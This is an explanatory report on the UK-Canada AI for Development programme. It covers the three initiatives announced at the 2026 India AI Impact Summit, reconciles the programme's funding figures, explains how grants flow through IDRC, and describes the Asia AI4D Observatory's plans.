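# The UK's £58 million AI for Development programme and the three initiatives announced at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit

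## What the UK and Canada announced in New Delhi

Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) is a joint programme of the British and Canadian governments. It pays universities, research institutes and charities, mainly in Africa and Asia, to study AI and build it for people commercial developers tend to neglect. In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the UK announced support for three AI4D projects: a research and policy network in Asia, a hub for African-language AI, and a computing cluster at the University of Cape Town. The £58 million cited in the announcement is the UK's whole contribution to AI4D, which dates from 2023, and the three projects will receive only part of it.

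### The press release of 16 February

The UK Government issued the press release *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) on the first day of the summit week. David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, led the British delegation. Most of the release is about Britain's own economy, including the £100 billion of private money its AI sector has attracted since mid-2024 and the £47.5 billion British firms earn from business in India. AI4D takes up a few lines in the middle and a note at the end.

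The Asia AI4D Observatory will support responsible AI and its governance across South and Southeast Asia, and will encourage uses of AI that protect people's rights and safeguard marginalised groups. The Masakhane African Languages Hub aims to make AI accessible in 40 African languages, "benefitting up to 700 million people". The "AI4D Compute Hub" at the University of Cape Town, which its Canadian funder calls the African Compute Initiative, will give African innovators the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

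The release gives no sum for any of the three projects, and its wording makes the £58 million figure easy to misread. The main text describes "3 new initiatives being announced as part of the £58 million" programme, and only the notes to editors make clear that £58 million is what the UK has contributed "overall". MLex's *UK to promote AI for growth, public services at Indian summit* (2026), a summary for subscribers to a regulatory news service, said Britain would bring "new funding" for the projects. That is a fair reading, since the release promises "new UK support", but it leaves open whether the government had found any extra money.

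### What Lammy said on the Friday

According to the press release, issued before the session, Lammy was "expected" to speak on a panel about languages on Friday 20 February and to announce support for the languages hub. He spoke as planned and announced all three projects himself. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026) has a transcript of the session, which begins partway through his opening remarks. In it, Lammy describes the languages hub as "genuinely African-led", the Cape Town machine as Africa's first dedicated AI cluster for the public sector, and the Observatory as a new network for research and governance. A Press Trust of India report, Rediff's *UK Deputy PM*, confirms the session and the Observatory announcement but gives the event a different title, "Speaking Everyone's Language".

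Two further announcements at the event were not in the press release. Lammy said that four more start-ups would get support through the GSMA Foundation, the charitable arm of the mobile phone industry's trade body. One of them, in Morocco, builds voice interfaces in local dialects for people with limited literacy. Chenai Chair, who directs the languages hub, then launched an open call for projects, LINGUA Africa, which the hub runs with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and the AI4D funders. By August, the organisers had chosen projects in health, farming, justice and other fields, according to Whitehead (2026) in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*.

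The transcript mentions neither £58 million nor 700 million, and its speakers give differing figures for languages and people. The 700 million figure is more than two years old. DevelopmentAid's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI*, a repost of a British press release from November 2023, lists bringing the benefits of AI to 700 million speakers of 46 African languages as one of the programme's goals.

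| Who and when | Languages | People |
|---|---|---|
| British government, November 2023 (DevelopmentAid) | 46 | 700 million speakers |
| British government, 16 February 2026 (UK Government) | 40 | Up to 700 million who benefit |
| David Lammy, 20 February 2026 (Digital Watch) | More than 40 | No figure in the transcript |
| Chenai Chair, 20 February 2026 (Digital Watch) | 50 | 1 billion |

Between 2023 and 2026 the government dropped six languages but kept the same number of people. The 2023 wording shows that this number counts speakers. Some of them also use English, French or another language that AI already handles well, and some have no phone or connection for using an AI tool. The "up to" figure is therefore best read as the number of people such tools could reach in principle.

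Lammy no longer holds the office in which he made these promises. Andy Burnham dismissed him on 20 July 2026, the day Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister, according to The Irish Times' *Andy Burnham wastes no time in purging his government of Starmer allies* (2026). Ed Miliband is the new Foreign Secretary, according to PBS's *UK's new prime minister gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters*, so he heads the ministry that pays for AI4D.

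### Who pays, and what they mean by responsible AI

That ministry is the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), which handles British diplomacy and overseas aid. Its Canadian partner is the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries. IDRC contributes its own money and also awards and manages the grants, so a university that wins AI4D money (a grantee) deals with IDRC, not the FCDO. IDRC started AI4D in 2020 with Sweden's development agency, according to IDRC's *Combatting inequality*, and the FCDO joined later. The current phase with the FCDO runs from April 2024 to March 2029.

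The British share is official development assistance (ODA), which is government aid that, by international definition, must have the economic development and welfare of poorer countries as its main purpose. The UK therefore has to justify AI4D by its benefits abroad, even when a press release mentions it alongside British jobs and exports. The UK measures its ODA as a share of gross national income, roughly the total income of the country's people and businesses. AI4D competes for aid money with vaccines, famine relief and everything else in the aid budget.

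AI4D's stated aim is "responsible AI", which IDRC (2026) defines as AI that is "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable". LIRNEasia, the Sri Lankan think tank that leads the Observatory, adds "context-appropriate" in its *AI4D Archives*. These broad goals can conflict. A health chatbot in Hausa would be more inclusive than one in English, but less safe if it got drug doses wrong more often. The definition has no rule for weighing inclusiveness against safety, so the meaning of "responsible" depends a good deal on what each grantee does.

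"Safe" also has a broader meaning here than it often does in debates about advanced AI. One of the AI4D partner events at the summit launched a Global South network on AI safety, and IDRC's description contrasts "distant speculative framings" with the systems people use now. The concern is at least as much about biased loan decisions or bad medical advice as about a future system that escapes control.

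### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The UK hosted the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 29 governments signed a declaration on developing AI safely. Signatories from the Global North dominated, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). AI4D was a side announcement at the summit. Ministers promised £38 million towards an £80 million collaboration with other funders, according to the UK Government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). Seoul hosted the second summit in 2024 and Paris the third in 2025, with India as co-chair. In a speech in New York, which the Permanent Mission of India to the UN published as *From Action to Impact* (2025), an Indian minister said that Bletchley dealt with the systemic risks of advanced AI, Seoul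 brought in ethics and inclusion, and Paris addressed how to put principles into practice.

New Delhi was the fourth summit, the first in the Global South and by far the largest. techUK's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) puts attendance at more than 300,000, against about 3,000 in Paris, while The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, says more than 500,000. The non-binding closing declaration had 89 signatories at first, and KNN India later counted 92 countries and international organisations.

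The summit in India focused on access and development partly because of who will use AI. The minister in New York argued that emerging and developing economies will account for most future users, and that for them the test is whether AI improves a clinic, a harvest or a school. The focus also reflected what India had already built. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government briefing from the Press Information Bureau, describes a public language platform that supports more than 36 written languages. It also describes a scheme that rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, for under 100 rupees an hour, which the government puts at less than half the world price. The work on African languages and the shared cluster in Cape Town therefore fitted an agenda that India was already pursuing at home. India also had its own standing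 in mind. Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, interprets the event as a bid to become a "rule-shaper and norm-setter" instead of a large market for other countries' products.

IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reported that language came up in almost every session that week, and that fewer than one person in five identifies as an English speaker. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made a voluntary pledge to improve how they test their systems across languages and cultures. If they keep it, they will be working on part of the same problem as the languages hub, with far more money.

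On the same Friday, Lammy and Narayan announced that £27 million was now available for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. The UK Government expects the money to back about 60 projects, according to its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

### Canada's part

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, led its delegation. IDRC's president, Julie Delahanty, and a vice-president, Maggie Gorman Vélez, came with him. Solomon's trip was largely about business. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to Republic of India* (2026) refers to partnerships with "high-growth economies" to drive investment and create jobs. South Asian Herald's *Canada Deepens AI Partnership with India* (2026) reports that he saw Canadian and Indian institutions sign two memoranda of understanding.

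IDRC handled the development work. India had organised the summit around seven working groups, and IDRC represented Canada as co-chair of the science group, alongside India and Singapore. The group brought funders, researchers and officials together to discuss how scientists in poorer countries could get access to equipment and collaborate with one another. The Asia Group's list of summit results includes an international network of AI-for-science institutions, which is close to what the working group was asking for.

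IDRC and its research partners took part in more than 30 sessions. One was a day-long seminar with J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. It examined which uses of AI for social good prove effective when evaluated. The AI4D funders hosted another session, which covered language, data and computing together. LIRNEasia and the JustJobs Network, two of the four bodies that lead the Observatory, ran a roundtable on AI and social empowerment.

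Delahanty also joined Lammy's panel, where she argued for the Cape Town cluster. Citing an IDRC study, she said computing capacity costs far more in African countries than in Germany or the UK, and that GPUs are hard to get. She said the new cluster "is going to change all that, we hope".

### What to ask of an announcement like this

The New Delhi announcement appears to cover new projects under an existing budget, since £38 million of the £58 million dates from the Bletchley summit. IDRC's *Three ways Canada can contribute* lists USD 18 million for the African languages initiative and USD 10 million for the compute initiative, and IDRC's *Asia AI4D Observatory* lists a grant of just under CAD 3 million over three years. Together that comes to about CAD 41 million, or a little over £20 million, which the UK is funding jointly with the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm and IDRC itself.

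The money goes to a university in Cape Town, a hub that passes much of its funding on to other groups, and four research and advocacy organisations in Asia. None of it goes to the 700 million people mentioned in the press release. For a farmer or a patient to benefit, a grantee has to produce something useful, somebody else has to build it into a service, and people have to choose to use it. Chair acknowledged this difficulty on the panel, asking whether anyone takes up a dataset once it exists. She said that 40% of the hub's funding would go to practical uses for this reason.

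The words "hub" and "observatory" don't make clear what will exist at the end, since either could describe a building, a fund, a website or a handful of staff. The Cape Town project is the easiest to pin down, because anyone can count GPUs and check whether they are running. The languages hub has promised datasets and an African benchmark (a standard test) for speech and text, which others can download and inspect. The Observatory will mostly produce research and advice, so it will be much harder to tell whether it has delivered. It also matters who pays for all three once the grant ends, since chips age and datasets need upkeep.

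A promise can be checked if it has a target, a date and a starting point. The press release gives targets of a sort, 40 languages and 700 million people, but it sets no date for reaching them and doesn't define what it means for AI to "work" in a language. Without a definition, even a speech recogniser that gets every third word wrong could count. The FCDO's annual review of the programme is a better place to check progress, because it is a published assessment in which officials score the programme's outputs against milestones they set in advance.

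## Where the £58 million comes from and how it reaches the projects

The UK promised the £58 million in two parts, £38 million at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and £20 million at the G7 summit in Italy in June 2024. Ministers had announced all of it twenty months before the New Delhi summit. The figure is hard to follow because the funders report in two currencies, round differently and sometimes include one another's money in their totals.

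### How the totals grew

IDRC and Sweden's development agency, Sida, started AI4D in 2020 with CAD 20 million. That money supported three university labs and three policy research hubs and led to nearly 100 local innovations, according to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*. IDRC built other programmes alongside AI4D. The timeline on AI4D's website includes CAD 8 million for pandemic research in 2021, CAD 15 million for AI in global health in 2022, and CAD 3 million for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries on how they govern AI. The FCDO's £58 million includes none of these earlier sums.

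The £80 million Bletchley collaboration also included money from Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, according to the UK Government. IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023) puts the collaboration at CAD 130 million over five years. The current phase of AI4D is a smaller partnership within it between the FCDO and IDRC, worth nearly CAD 70 million, of which IDRC contributed CAD 11.2 million. The other CAD 60 million or so in the collaboration came from other funders, so the £80 million is roughly double AI4D's budget.

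In June 2024 the two governments extended AI4D to Asia and the Pacific. The UK added CAD 34.7 million and IDRC added CAD 6.9 million, according to IDRC's *Combatting inequality with safe, responsible AI in the Indo-Pacific region*. AI4D lists the UK contribution as £20 million, which implies a rate of about CAD 1.735 to the pound. IDRC put the new total at CAD 100 million, although its figures add up to about CAD 111 million. IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025) put the partnership's value at CAD 110 million. The extra CAD 10 million is probably due to rounding, not new money.

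The FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), its first annual review of the programme, has the budget in pounds: £63.6 million in all, of which £53 million comes from the FCDO. At the June 2024 rate, £63.6 million is CAD 110 million, which matches IDRC's total. The Canadian shares nearly match too. The FCDO's figures leave £10.6 million for IDRC, or about CAD 18.4 million, and IDRC's two contributions come to CAD 18.1 million. (In June 2025 IDRC gave a slightly lower figure, a CAD 16 million Canadian commitment plus CAD 1.5 million for computing.)

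| When | Sum | Whose money it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CAD 20 million | IDRC and Sida | AI4D |
| November 2023 | £80 million (CAD 130 million) | All funders in the Bletchley collaboration | UK Government, IDRC |
| November 2023 | £38 million | UK | UK Government |
| November 2023 | Nearly CAD 70 million | FCDO and IDRC | IDRC |
| June 2024 | £20 million (CAD 34.7 million) | UK, for the Indo-Pacific | AI4D, IDRC |
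| June 2024 | CAD 6.9 million | IDRC, for the Indo-Pacific | IDRC |
| April 2025 | £53 million | FCDO | FCDO |
| April 2025 | £63.6 million | FCDO and IDRC | FCDO |
| June 2025 | CAD 110 million | FCDO and IDRC | IDRC |

### The £5 million that does not fit

According to the notes to the UK government's February press release, *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026), the UK "has contributed" £58 million. That wording is loose, since the programme runs until 2029 and the FCDO had paid out only a fraction of the money by its first review. The sum is also £5 million more than the FCDO's budget for the programme in April 2025.

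The FCDO may never have meant to send the full £38 million promised at Bletchley through IDRC. IDRC's 2023 figures suggest this. If the partnership was worth nearly CAD 70 million and IDRC contributed CAD 11.2 million, the FCDO's share was under CAD 59 million, or about £34 million at the June 2024 rate. Adding the £20 million for Asia gives £54 million, close to the £53 million in the review. The remaining few million could be AI4D money that the FCDO spends in other ways. Alternatively, ministers may have raised the budget by £5 million after April 2025, though it would then be quite a coincidence that the new total equals the two earlier promises combined. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, but £53 million is the safer figure for money that passes through IDRC to grantees.

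Some Indian outlets reported a figure much larger than £58 million. The Press Trust of India, the country's main news agency, called AI4D a programme of "more than 100 million pounds". Other outlets carried its report, including ETV Bharat in *Delhi Summit 'Important Moment' To Unlock Full Benefits Of AI* (2026) and Outlook India in *UK Champions AI For Global Growth At New Delhi Summit*. The most likely explanation is a currency mix-up, because IDRC describes AI4D as an investment of "more than CAD100 million", and CAD100 million was worth a little under £58 million at the June 2024 rate. The agency was working from a British statement issued before the summit, so the error may have come from the British side. Someone may instead have meant the wider group of funders, which claims more than USD 100 million in commitments.

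The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) has the opposite problem. It calls AI4D a "£58 million co-funded partnership" between the FCDO and IDRC, which makes £58 million the total for both countries. The press release is easy to read this way, and CAD 100 million happens to convert to almost £58 million. But the two British promises add up to £58 million without any Canadian money. If the university were right, the UK's share would be only about £48 million, assuming the two funders split the total as they do in the annual review.

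The FCDO has a separate programme with a similar name that could be confused with AI4D. *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* describes its research on weather prediction, crop engineering and drug discovery. The new programme builds on AI4D, but its budget shouldn't be added to the £58 million.

### What the three projects cost

The Asia AI4D Observatory has a three-year budget of CAD 2,998,300, according to IDRC. The African Compute Initiative has CAD 8,373,900 over three years, according to IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative*. The FCDO recorded an £8 million joint investment with the Gates Foundation for the languages hub. The table converts the Canadian budgets at the June 2024 rate.

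| Project | Budget | In pounds | Share of £58 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia AI4D Observatory | CAD 2,998,300 | £1.7 million | 3% |
| African Compute Initiative | CAD 8,373,900 | £4.8 million | 8% |
| Masakhane African Languages Hub | About £8 million | £8 million | 14% |
| All three | | About £14.6 million | 25% |

The combined share depends more on who pays than on the exchange rate, since a 10% change in the rate would move it by only about one percentage point. The 25% figure assumes the UK pays for everything, but the Gates Foundation is paying for part of the languages hub and IDRC is contributing to the partnership as a whole. If the Gates Foundation pays half of the £8 million and the UK pays five-sixths of all other project costs (its share of the FCDO-IDRC budget), the three projects would take about £9 million of British money, or 15% of the £58 million. The real split may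 be different, but 25% is a high estimate on these budgets.

IDRC gives larger figures for the two African projects, totalling USD 28 million, which probably include money from other funders. On those figures, the three projects would cost the equivalent of about two-fifths of the £58 million, though the UK would provide only part of that money.

The Observatory was the newest of the three initiatives in February 2026, the month LIRNEasia gives for its launch. The money for Asia had been on offer since June 2024, and in early 2025 a research group called Digital Asia Hub was consulting people in the region about how to spend it.

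The languages hub was further along. In April 2025 the FCDO described its language work as set up and "close to being launched", with the £8 million already agreed. The "new UK support" promised in February 2026 had no stated sum, so it is impossible to tell whether it is an additional grant or the first public mention of the British part of that £8 million.

The compute project had also been in preparation for at least ten months. By April 2025 it had attracted money from the Gates Foundation and from USAID, the American aid agency, before the US government restructured it. IDRC promised its CAD 1.5 million for computing in June 2025, at the G7 summit in Canada. The university announced the project on 26 March 2026, five weeks after the British announcement, and expected the cluster to be running within a year.

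At the New Delhi summit, one project launched and Britain publicly backed two others that the funders had been putting together since at least early 2025. All of this fits within the £58 million.

### From the FCDO to a research team

The money moves in four steps.

1. The FCDO approves a business case, which explains what the programme should achieve and why it is worth the cost. For AI4D, officials had to show that it would keep costs down, turn money into useful work, choose work likely to make a difference, and include people who usually miss out.
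2. The FCDO pays IDRC. The current phase began on 15 April 2024, and a year later the FCDO had paid out £6,455,678.
3. IDRC awards grants. It assesses the risks of each grantee before signing, sets the payment schedule accordingly, and checks budgets and spending against its own rules on day rates and expenses. In the first year it took on 34 projects, of which 15 came over from the earlier phase.
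4. Some grantees pass part of their grant on to smaller teams. Four health hubs work this way, choosing and funding projects in their own regions.

The funding chain can be longer than this. At Cape Town, the social scientist Annette Hübschle leads research into who gets to use the new cluster and what keeps others out. The FCDO and IDRC fund it through the Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser, so British money passes through two other organisations before it reaches the university. The chain can also be shorter. Hub Cymru Africa's *AI4D Innovation Scaling Challenge* advertised grants of USD 100,000 for AI tools already in use, and individual researchers, start-ups and universities could apply directly until September 2025.

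In the first year, 86% of the FCDO's budget was for research and dissemination, 4.9% for delivery (staff and travel) and 9.1% for indirect costs. The indirect costs equal about 10% of the other two items combined, so they look like a standard overhead charge. These proportions seem reasonable for a funder that selects and supervises dozens of projects in several regions. But they cover only the top of the funding chain, so they don't show what share reaches a small team at the bottom. The 86% also includes consultants, scoping studies and work on sharing results, and universities and hubs have running costs of their own.

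Two bodies oversee the programme. The executive committee, which has one senior official from each funder, approves plans and budgets, decides how much risk to accept, and answers for the programme's value for money. Below it, a management group reviews spending, progress and risks every quarter. Unusually, IDRC both proposes the budgets and holds one of the two seats on the committee that approves them. The FCDO is the main outside check, but British officials need to know enough about the projects to challenge IDRC's choices.

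Projects needed financial approval from both funders, which the FCDO called a "double burden". To fix this, the funders divided up the budget for Asia so that each pays the full cost of particular items. This should save time and, if they publish the breakdown, make it easier to see which of the Observatory's costs the UK pays.

Canadian rules still apply to the whole programme because a Canadian public body awards the grants. Canada bars its research funders from supporting researchers who have ties to certain foreign institutions, which it calls Named Research Organizations. In early 2025 IDRC was studying how many researchers in poorer Indo-Pacific countries had such ties, since the rule could limit its choice of partners there. A Canadian security policy could therefore keep British money from an Asian university that British ministers would have been willing to fund.

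Spending will also have to speed up. The £6.46 million paid in the first year was about 12% of the FCDO's £53 million. That leaves £46.5 million for the following four years, or £11.6 million a year, nearly twice the initial rate. A slow start is normal for a research programme, and the FCDO described the year as one of design and setting up. But the review warned that a sudden rise in funding for languages and computing could overwhelm the fairly small number of African institutions able to manage it. IDRC was considering sending some of the money through larger intermediary organisations. That would reduce the risk of a small institute losing control of its accounts, but it would add another organisation between IDRC and the projects.

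The review came too early to offer much assurance about how grantees had spent the money. It was dated two weeks after the end of the financial year, and the latest audited statement it listed was from 31 March 2024, before the current phase began.

### The other funders

The FCDO and IDRC also convene the AI4D Funders Collaborative, which began meeting regularly in 2023. Its original core members were the FCDO, IDRC, Germany's development ministry and the Gates Foundation. Its website now also lists Japan's aid agency, Google's charitable arm, Sida and Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation that funds science. USAID took part until the American government restructured it.

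The Collaborative mainly helps funders coordinate. Members exchange information, check that they aren't funding the same thing twice, and form small working groups, or "sprints", on subjects such as languages, computing and evaluation. They sometimes fund different parts of the same project and sometimes pool their money. The languages hub is the clearest example so far, since the Gates Foundation helped design it as well as fund it.

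This helps grantees, who might otherwise have to satisfy several funders with separate plans. It also makes the totals harder to interpret, because each funder can present the same project as part of its own spending. The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which tests whether AI tools help people, is an example. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* describes it as a £2.75 million initiative, with £1 million from the FCDO, inside a wider USD 7.5 million collaboration with Google.org. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* puts the investment at more than CAD 5 million. All four figures may be accurate, but adding them would count some of the money several times.

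The same caution applies to the Collaborative's own commitment of more than USD 100 million. It resembles the Bletchley announcement, which the British government also gave as USD 100 million, and it is not additional to AI4D. During the first year, officials removed bringing funders together around a common approach from the programme's list of outputs, so the FCDO no longer scores how well the group works.

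### What the rest of the money supports

If delivery and indirect costs stay at 14%, they will take about £8 million of the £58 million. The three New Delhi projects account for another £14.6 million. The remaining £35 million or so, most of the British contribution, goes to work that the press release didn't mention.

University labs are the most visible part of the programme. By April 2025 AI4D had 12 labs at public universities in 11 African countries, though those in Nigeria and Ethiopia had not yet opened. The FCDO supports ten of the 12, in Senegal (two labs), Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania, Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia. IDRC alone funds the labs in Mali and Burkina Faso. Even without the two unopened labs, the programme had met the British government's Bletchley goal of creating or expanding at least eight.

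The labs train postgraduates and bring computer scientists together with people from other fields. Researchers at the Responsible AI Lab of Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology have recorded people from different regions reading the same three English passages, so developers can build speech systems that handle Ghanaian accents. Others there are working on an AI-enabled wheelchair and aids for people with impaired sight or hearing. The lab also gets money from the French embassy and works with Google. IDRC gave it an extra grant to help the other labs work together.

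AI4D also supports three policy hubs, one each for West and Central Africa, East Africa and Southern Africa. Their job is to turn research into advice that governments can use. Niyel, a women-led advocacy firm in Senegal, runs the West and Central Africa hub and explains to French-speaking governments what they might gain or lose from different AI policies. Researchers in the wider programme have helped draft several national AI strategies and the African Union's continental one. The Observatory is supposed to do similar work in Asia, so AI4D already has some experience to draw on.

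A further part goes to innovation networks, which look for promising uses of AI in a particular field and fund them with small grants. The three African networks cover food, health and gender, with coordinators in Kenya, Uganda and Senegal. Other health networks extend to Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. One project in the pandemic-preparedness network trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats to identify species that might carry disease. The model was 92% accurate. In Nigeria, women farmers helped design a tool for growing and selling the Nsukka yellow pepper. The African Centre for Technology Studies, a research institute in Kenya, pairs innovators with mentors who help them check their tools for harms before wider use.

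Safety has become a larger part of the programme since the first review. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security launched on 28 September 2025, according to the University of Cape Town's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025). The university runs the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance, and it is the first AI4D lab to focus on policy and governance. In its announcement, the IDRC calls it the twelfth lab in sub-Saharan Africa. The FCDO had already counted 12 in April, probably because it included labs that weren't yet open.

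The hub's researchers are to build tools that detect AI risks in several African languages, develop rules suited to African conditions, train students and officials, and work with communities to decide which harms matter most. A safety test written in English may miss a dangerous answer in Hausa or Amharic, and a company in California has little reason to look for it. The hub could therefore contribute to AI safety generally, provided it publishes tests others can run.

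It also gives Cape Town two important parts of AI4D, the safety hub and the shared cluster. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician and interim director of the university's AI initiative, has spoken publicly for both. One practical reason to put them together is that testing large models takes computing power. But doing so also concentrates money and influence at a well-equipped university in one of Africa's richest countries, when the programme is meant to spread them more widely. How open the cluster is to researchers elsewhere will matter a good deal.

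The Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation, which AI4D's partners launched in New Delhi, extends the safety work beyond Africa.

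## The Asia AI4D Observatory: tracking and advising on responsible AI

The Asia AI4D Observatory, launched in February 2026, will spend three years collecting comparable evidence on how countries in South and Southeast Asia develop and govern AI, turning it into advice, and training people to use it. It will study AI systems built by others and will not build its own or regulate anyone. For example, if a ministry in Nepal wanted rules for AI in hospitals, its officials could look up what neighbouring countries require, find hospitals that already use such tools, ask the observatory's researchers to comment on a draft, and take a course on how to enforce the final version.

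### Who runs it

LIRNEasia, a Sri Lankan think tank, leads the observatory with three partners and has the most direct experience of this kind of work. Two of its researchers, Merl Chandana and Sukitha Bandaranayake, wrote the Asian regional report for the Global Index on Responsible AI, according to LIRNEasia's *Responsible AI in Asia* (2025). They therefore know how such an index works and where its data are limited. LIRNEasia also has good access to policymakers in Sri Lanka. The chairman of the country's national AI strategy committee gave the keynote at LIRNEasia's first workshop on AI for social good, in March 2024.

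The East-West Management Institute is an American non-profit that works on legal reform and civil society. The JustJobs Network studies employment, and its roundtable with LIRNEasia at the New Delhi summit partly covered how AI will affect labour markets. EngageMedia campaigns for digital rights and knows the region's activists. Its August 2025 assembly in Kuala Lumpur drew 531 people from at least 25 countries, according to its *DRAPAC25 Public Report*.

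The partners have more expertise in law, rights and work than in engineering. That suits a project about governance, but they may need outside help to judge whether an AI tool works as its developer claims.

### The plan for three years

LIRNEasia (2026) divides the work into four strands, the first of which is gathering evidence. Researchers will compare countries' progress against benchmarks and map six "enablers" that affect how well a country can use AI: data, compute, algorithms, skills and labour, the climate for innovation and investment, and policy and regulation. They will also build a repository of examples of responsible AI applied to real problems.

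In the second strand, the partners will turn this evidence into briefings, policy tools and assessment methods. The third covers training, advice to governments, and a community of practice, a standing group of people who do similar work and learn from one another. The fourth is meant to bring women, people with disabilities and Indigenous communities into the work in selected countries. The partners also plan to consider AI's use of water, energy and land throughout.

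| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | Studies of the six enablers and of existing AI indices; a community of practice; one or more frameworks for evaluating AI innovations |
| Years 2 and 3 | Work with governments; training; "scope-a-thons" for developers; at least one large regional meeting |
| All three years | Updates to the benchmarks, the maps and the repository |

The order makes sense because advisers need evidence to base their advice on. But it leaves only two years for the advisory work, which is supposed to change policy, and laws often take longer than that. The evaluation framework matters most in the first year because it should determine which projects get into the repository. If the partners fill the repository before they agree on what counts as responsible, it will simply list the projects that developers chose to submit.

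By July 2026 LIRNEasia had begun the enabler studies and a review of existing indices to find out where countries stand and what the indices miss. It had published little by mid-August, when its page of AI4D posts still carried only the launch announcement. This is normal six months into a research grant. The first real test will be whether it publishes the year 1 studies and framework by early 2027.

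### What the evidence might look like for Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka is a useful example because LIRNEasia knows it well and the country has a national AI strategy for 2024 to 2028. On the policy enabler, a benchmark would be more useful if it recorded how many of the strategy's actions have a budget and a responsible agency, and how many are complete, rather than only whether a strategy exists. The strategy ends just before the observatory does, so the partners could compare what the government promised with what it did, in time to influence the next strategy.

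LIRNEasia's staff have been more critical of data than of any other enabler. Ashwini Natesan, a research fellow at LIRNEasia, argued in May 2026 that Sri Lanka should settle how it collects, shares and protects data before it turns to advanced algorithms, according to the organisation's *Responsible AI Archives*. Useful evidence would include which public datasets a hospital or university can lawfully use, how long it takes to get them, and what happens when someone complains about misuse.

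For algorithms, the most informative figure would be how often leading models make mistakes in Sinhala and Tamil compared with English on the same questions. For compute, it would be what a Sri Lankan university lab in Colombo pays for an hour on a GPU and how long it waits for one. India's public GPU rental scheme provides a price for comparison, and if the Colombo lab pays several times as much, ethics guidelines will not solve that problem.

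Skills and labour covers the people who build AI and the people whose jobs it changes. Researchers could count AI graduates and how many of them leave the country, and survey employers about which tasks they have automated. On investment, they would want to know how much money local AI firms raise and how many public-sector pilots continue after their funding ends. Chandana has said that Sri Lanka has several such pilots.

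Surveys matter because much of the AI in use is hard to see from outside. Banks, for example, can use AI to decide who gets a loan even in a country with few well-known AI companies. In December 2025 Chandana argued that Sri Lanka had widely adopted AI, citing its use in health, retail, transport, finance and e-commerce. LIRNEasia's published commentary on Sri Lanka is mostly about data, policy and adoption, so the mapping could probably add most by providing hard figures on compute, skills and investment.

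### How the funders prepared

The UK and Canada announced money for Asia in June 2024, and the observatory launched twenty months later. In the meantime, Digital Asia Hub carried out a scoping study to find research and innovation worth funding. The study drew on desk research, visits and interviews, according to the FCDO, and on a large consultation held in February 2025 alongside RightsCon, an international conference on digital rights. The conference took place in Taipei and online, and Chandana and LIRNEasia's chief executive, Helani Galpaya, spoke there, according to LIRNEasia (2025).

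Holding the consultation there was a cheap way to reach many informed people at once. It may also have focused the discussion more on rights and regulation, since a digital rights conference attracts more campaigners than hospital managers or farm advisers. The observatory's design also emphasises rights and regulation.

The observatory is one of several AI4D grants in the region. Another, worth CAD 2,932,300, will set up three university-style research labs and a hub to coordinate them, according to IDRC's *AI4D labs coordination hub for Asia*. The two grants total about CAD 5.9 million, equivalent to roughly a sixth of the CAD 35 million that AI4D lists for its expansion into the Indo-Pacific. IDRC is also funding a regional network on AI and gender equality that hopes to influence AI governance. Separately, the consultancy EY produced *AI for Sustainable Development in ASEAN* (2025), a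 study for the FCDO on responsible AI in Southeast Asian schools and universities.

These projects could easily interview the same officials about the same subjects. They could also help one another, since the labs would have the engineers the observatory seems to lack, and the observatory could give the labs access to ministries.

### Canada's restriction on research partners

Canada's rule on researchers with ties to certain foreign institutions applies only to research that aims to advance a sensitive technology. Research that "will merely use an existing technology" is exempt, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023). The rule covers only current ties, so a researcher who once studied at a listed university is eligible, but one who works there now, or who gets money, lab access or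 software from it, is not.

AI is among the sensitive fields. The first version of the list had roughly 90 institutions in China, 11 in Iran and six in Russia, according to The Peak's *Feds list over 100 foreign institutions deemed security risks for tech research*. None of those countries is in South or Southeast Asia, so the rule mainly affects people there who also have a post or funding elsewhere. A computer scientist in Hanoi with a visiting position at a listed Chinese university would have to give it up or stay off the project.

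IDRC has its own forms for this, dated July 2026. Under its *Attestation pour les travaux de recherche visant à faire progresser les domaines* (2026), each researcher with a named role signs a statement that they have no such ties, and IDRC can end the grant if one of them later acquires a tie. Its *Déclaration de l'organisation présentant la demande de subvention* (2026) requires the lead organisation to keep these statements on file and impose the same duties on any group it passes money to for sensitive research. A small charity may find that burdensome even if all its staff are eligible.

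Most of the observatory's work should fall outside the rule, because comparing laws and cataloguing projects doesn't advance a technology. The evaluation framework could be harder to classify if the partners invent new technical tests. The labs are much more likely to fall under the rule, since their work probably includes building new AI methods.

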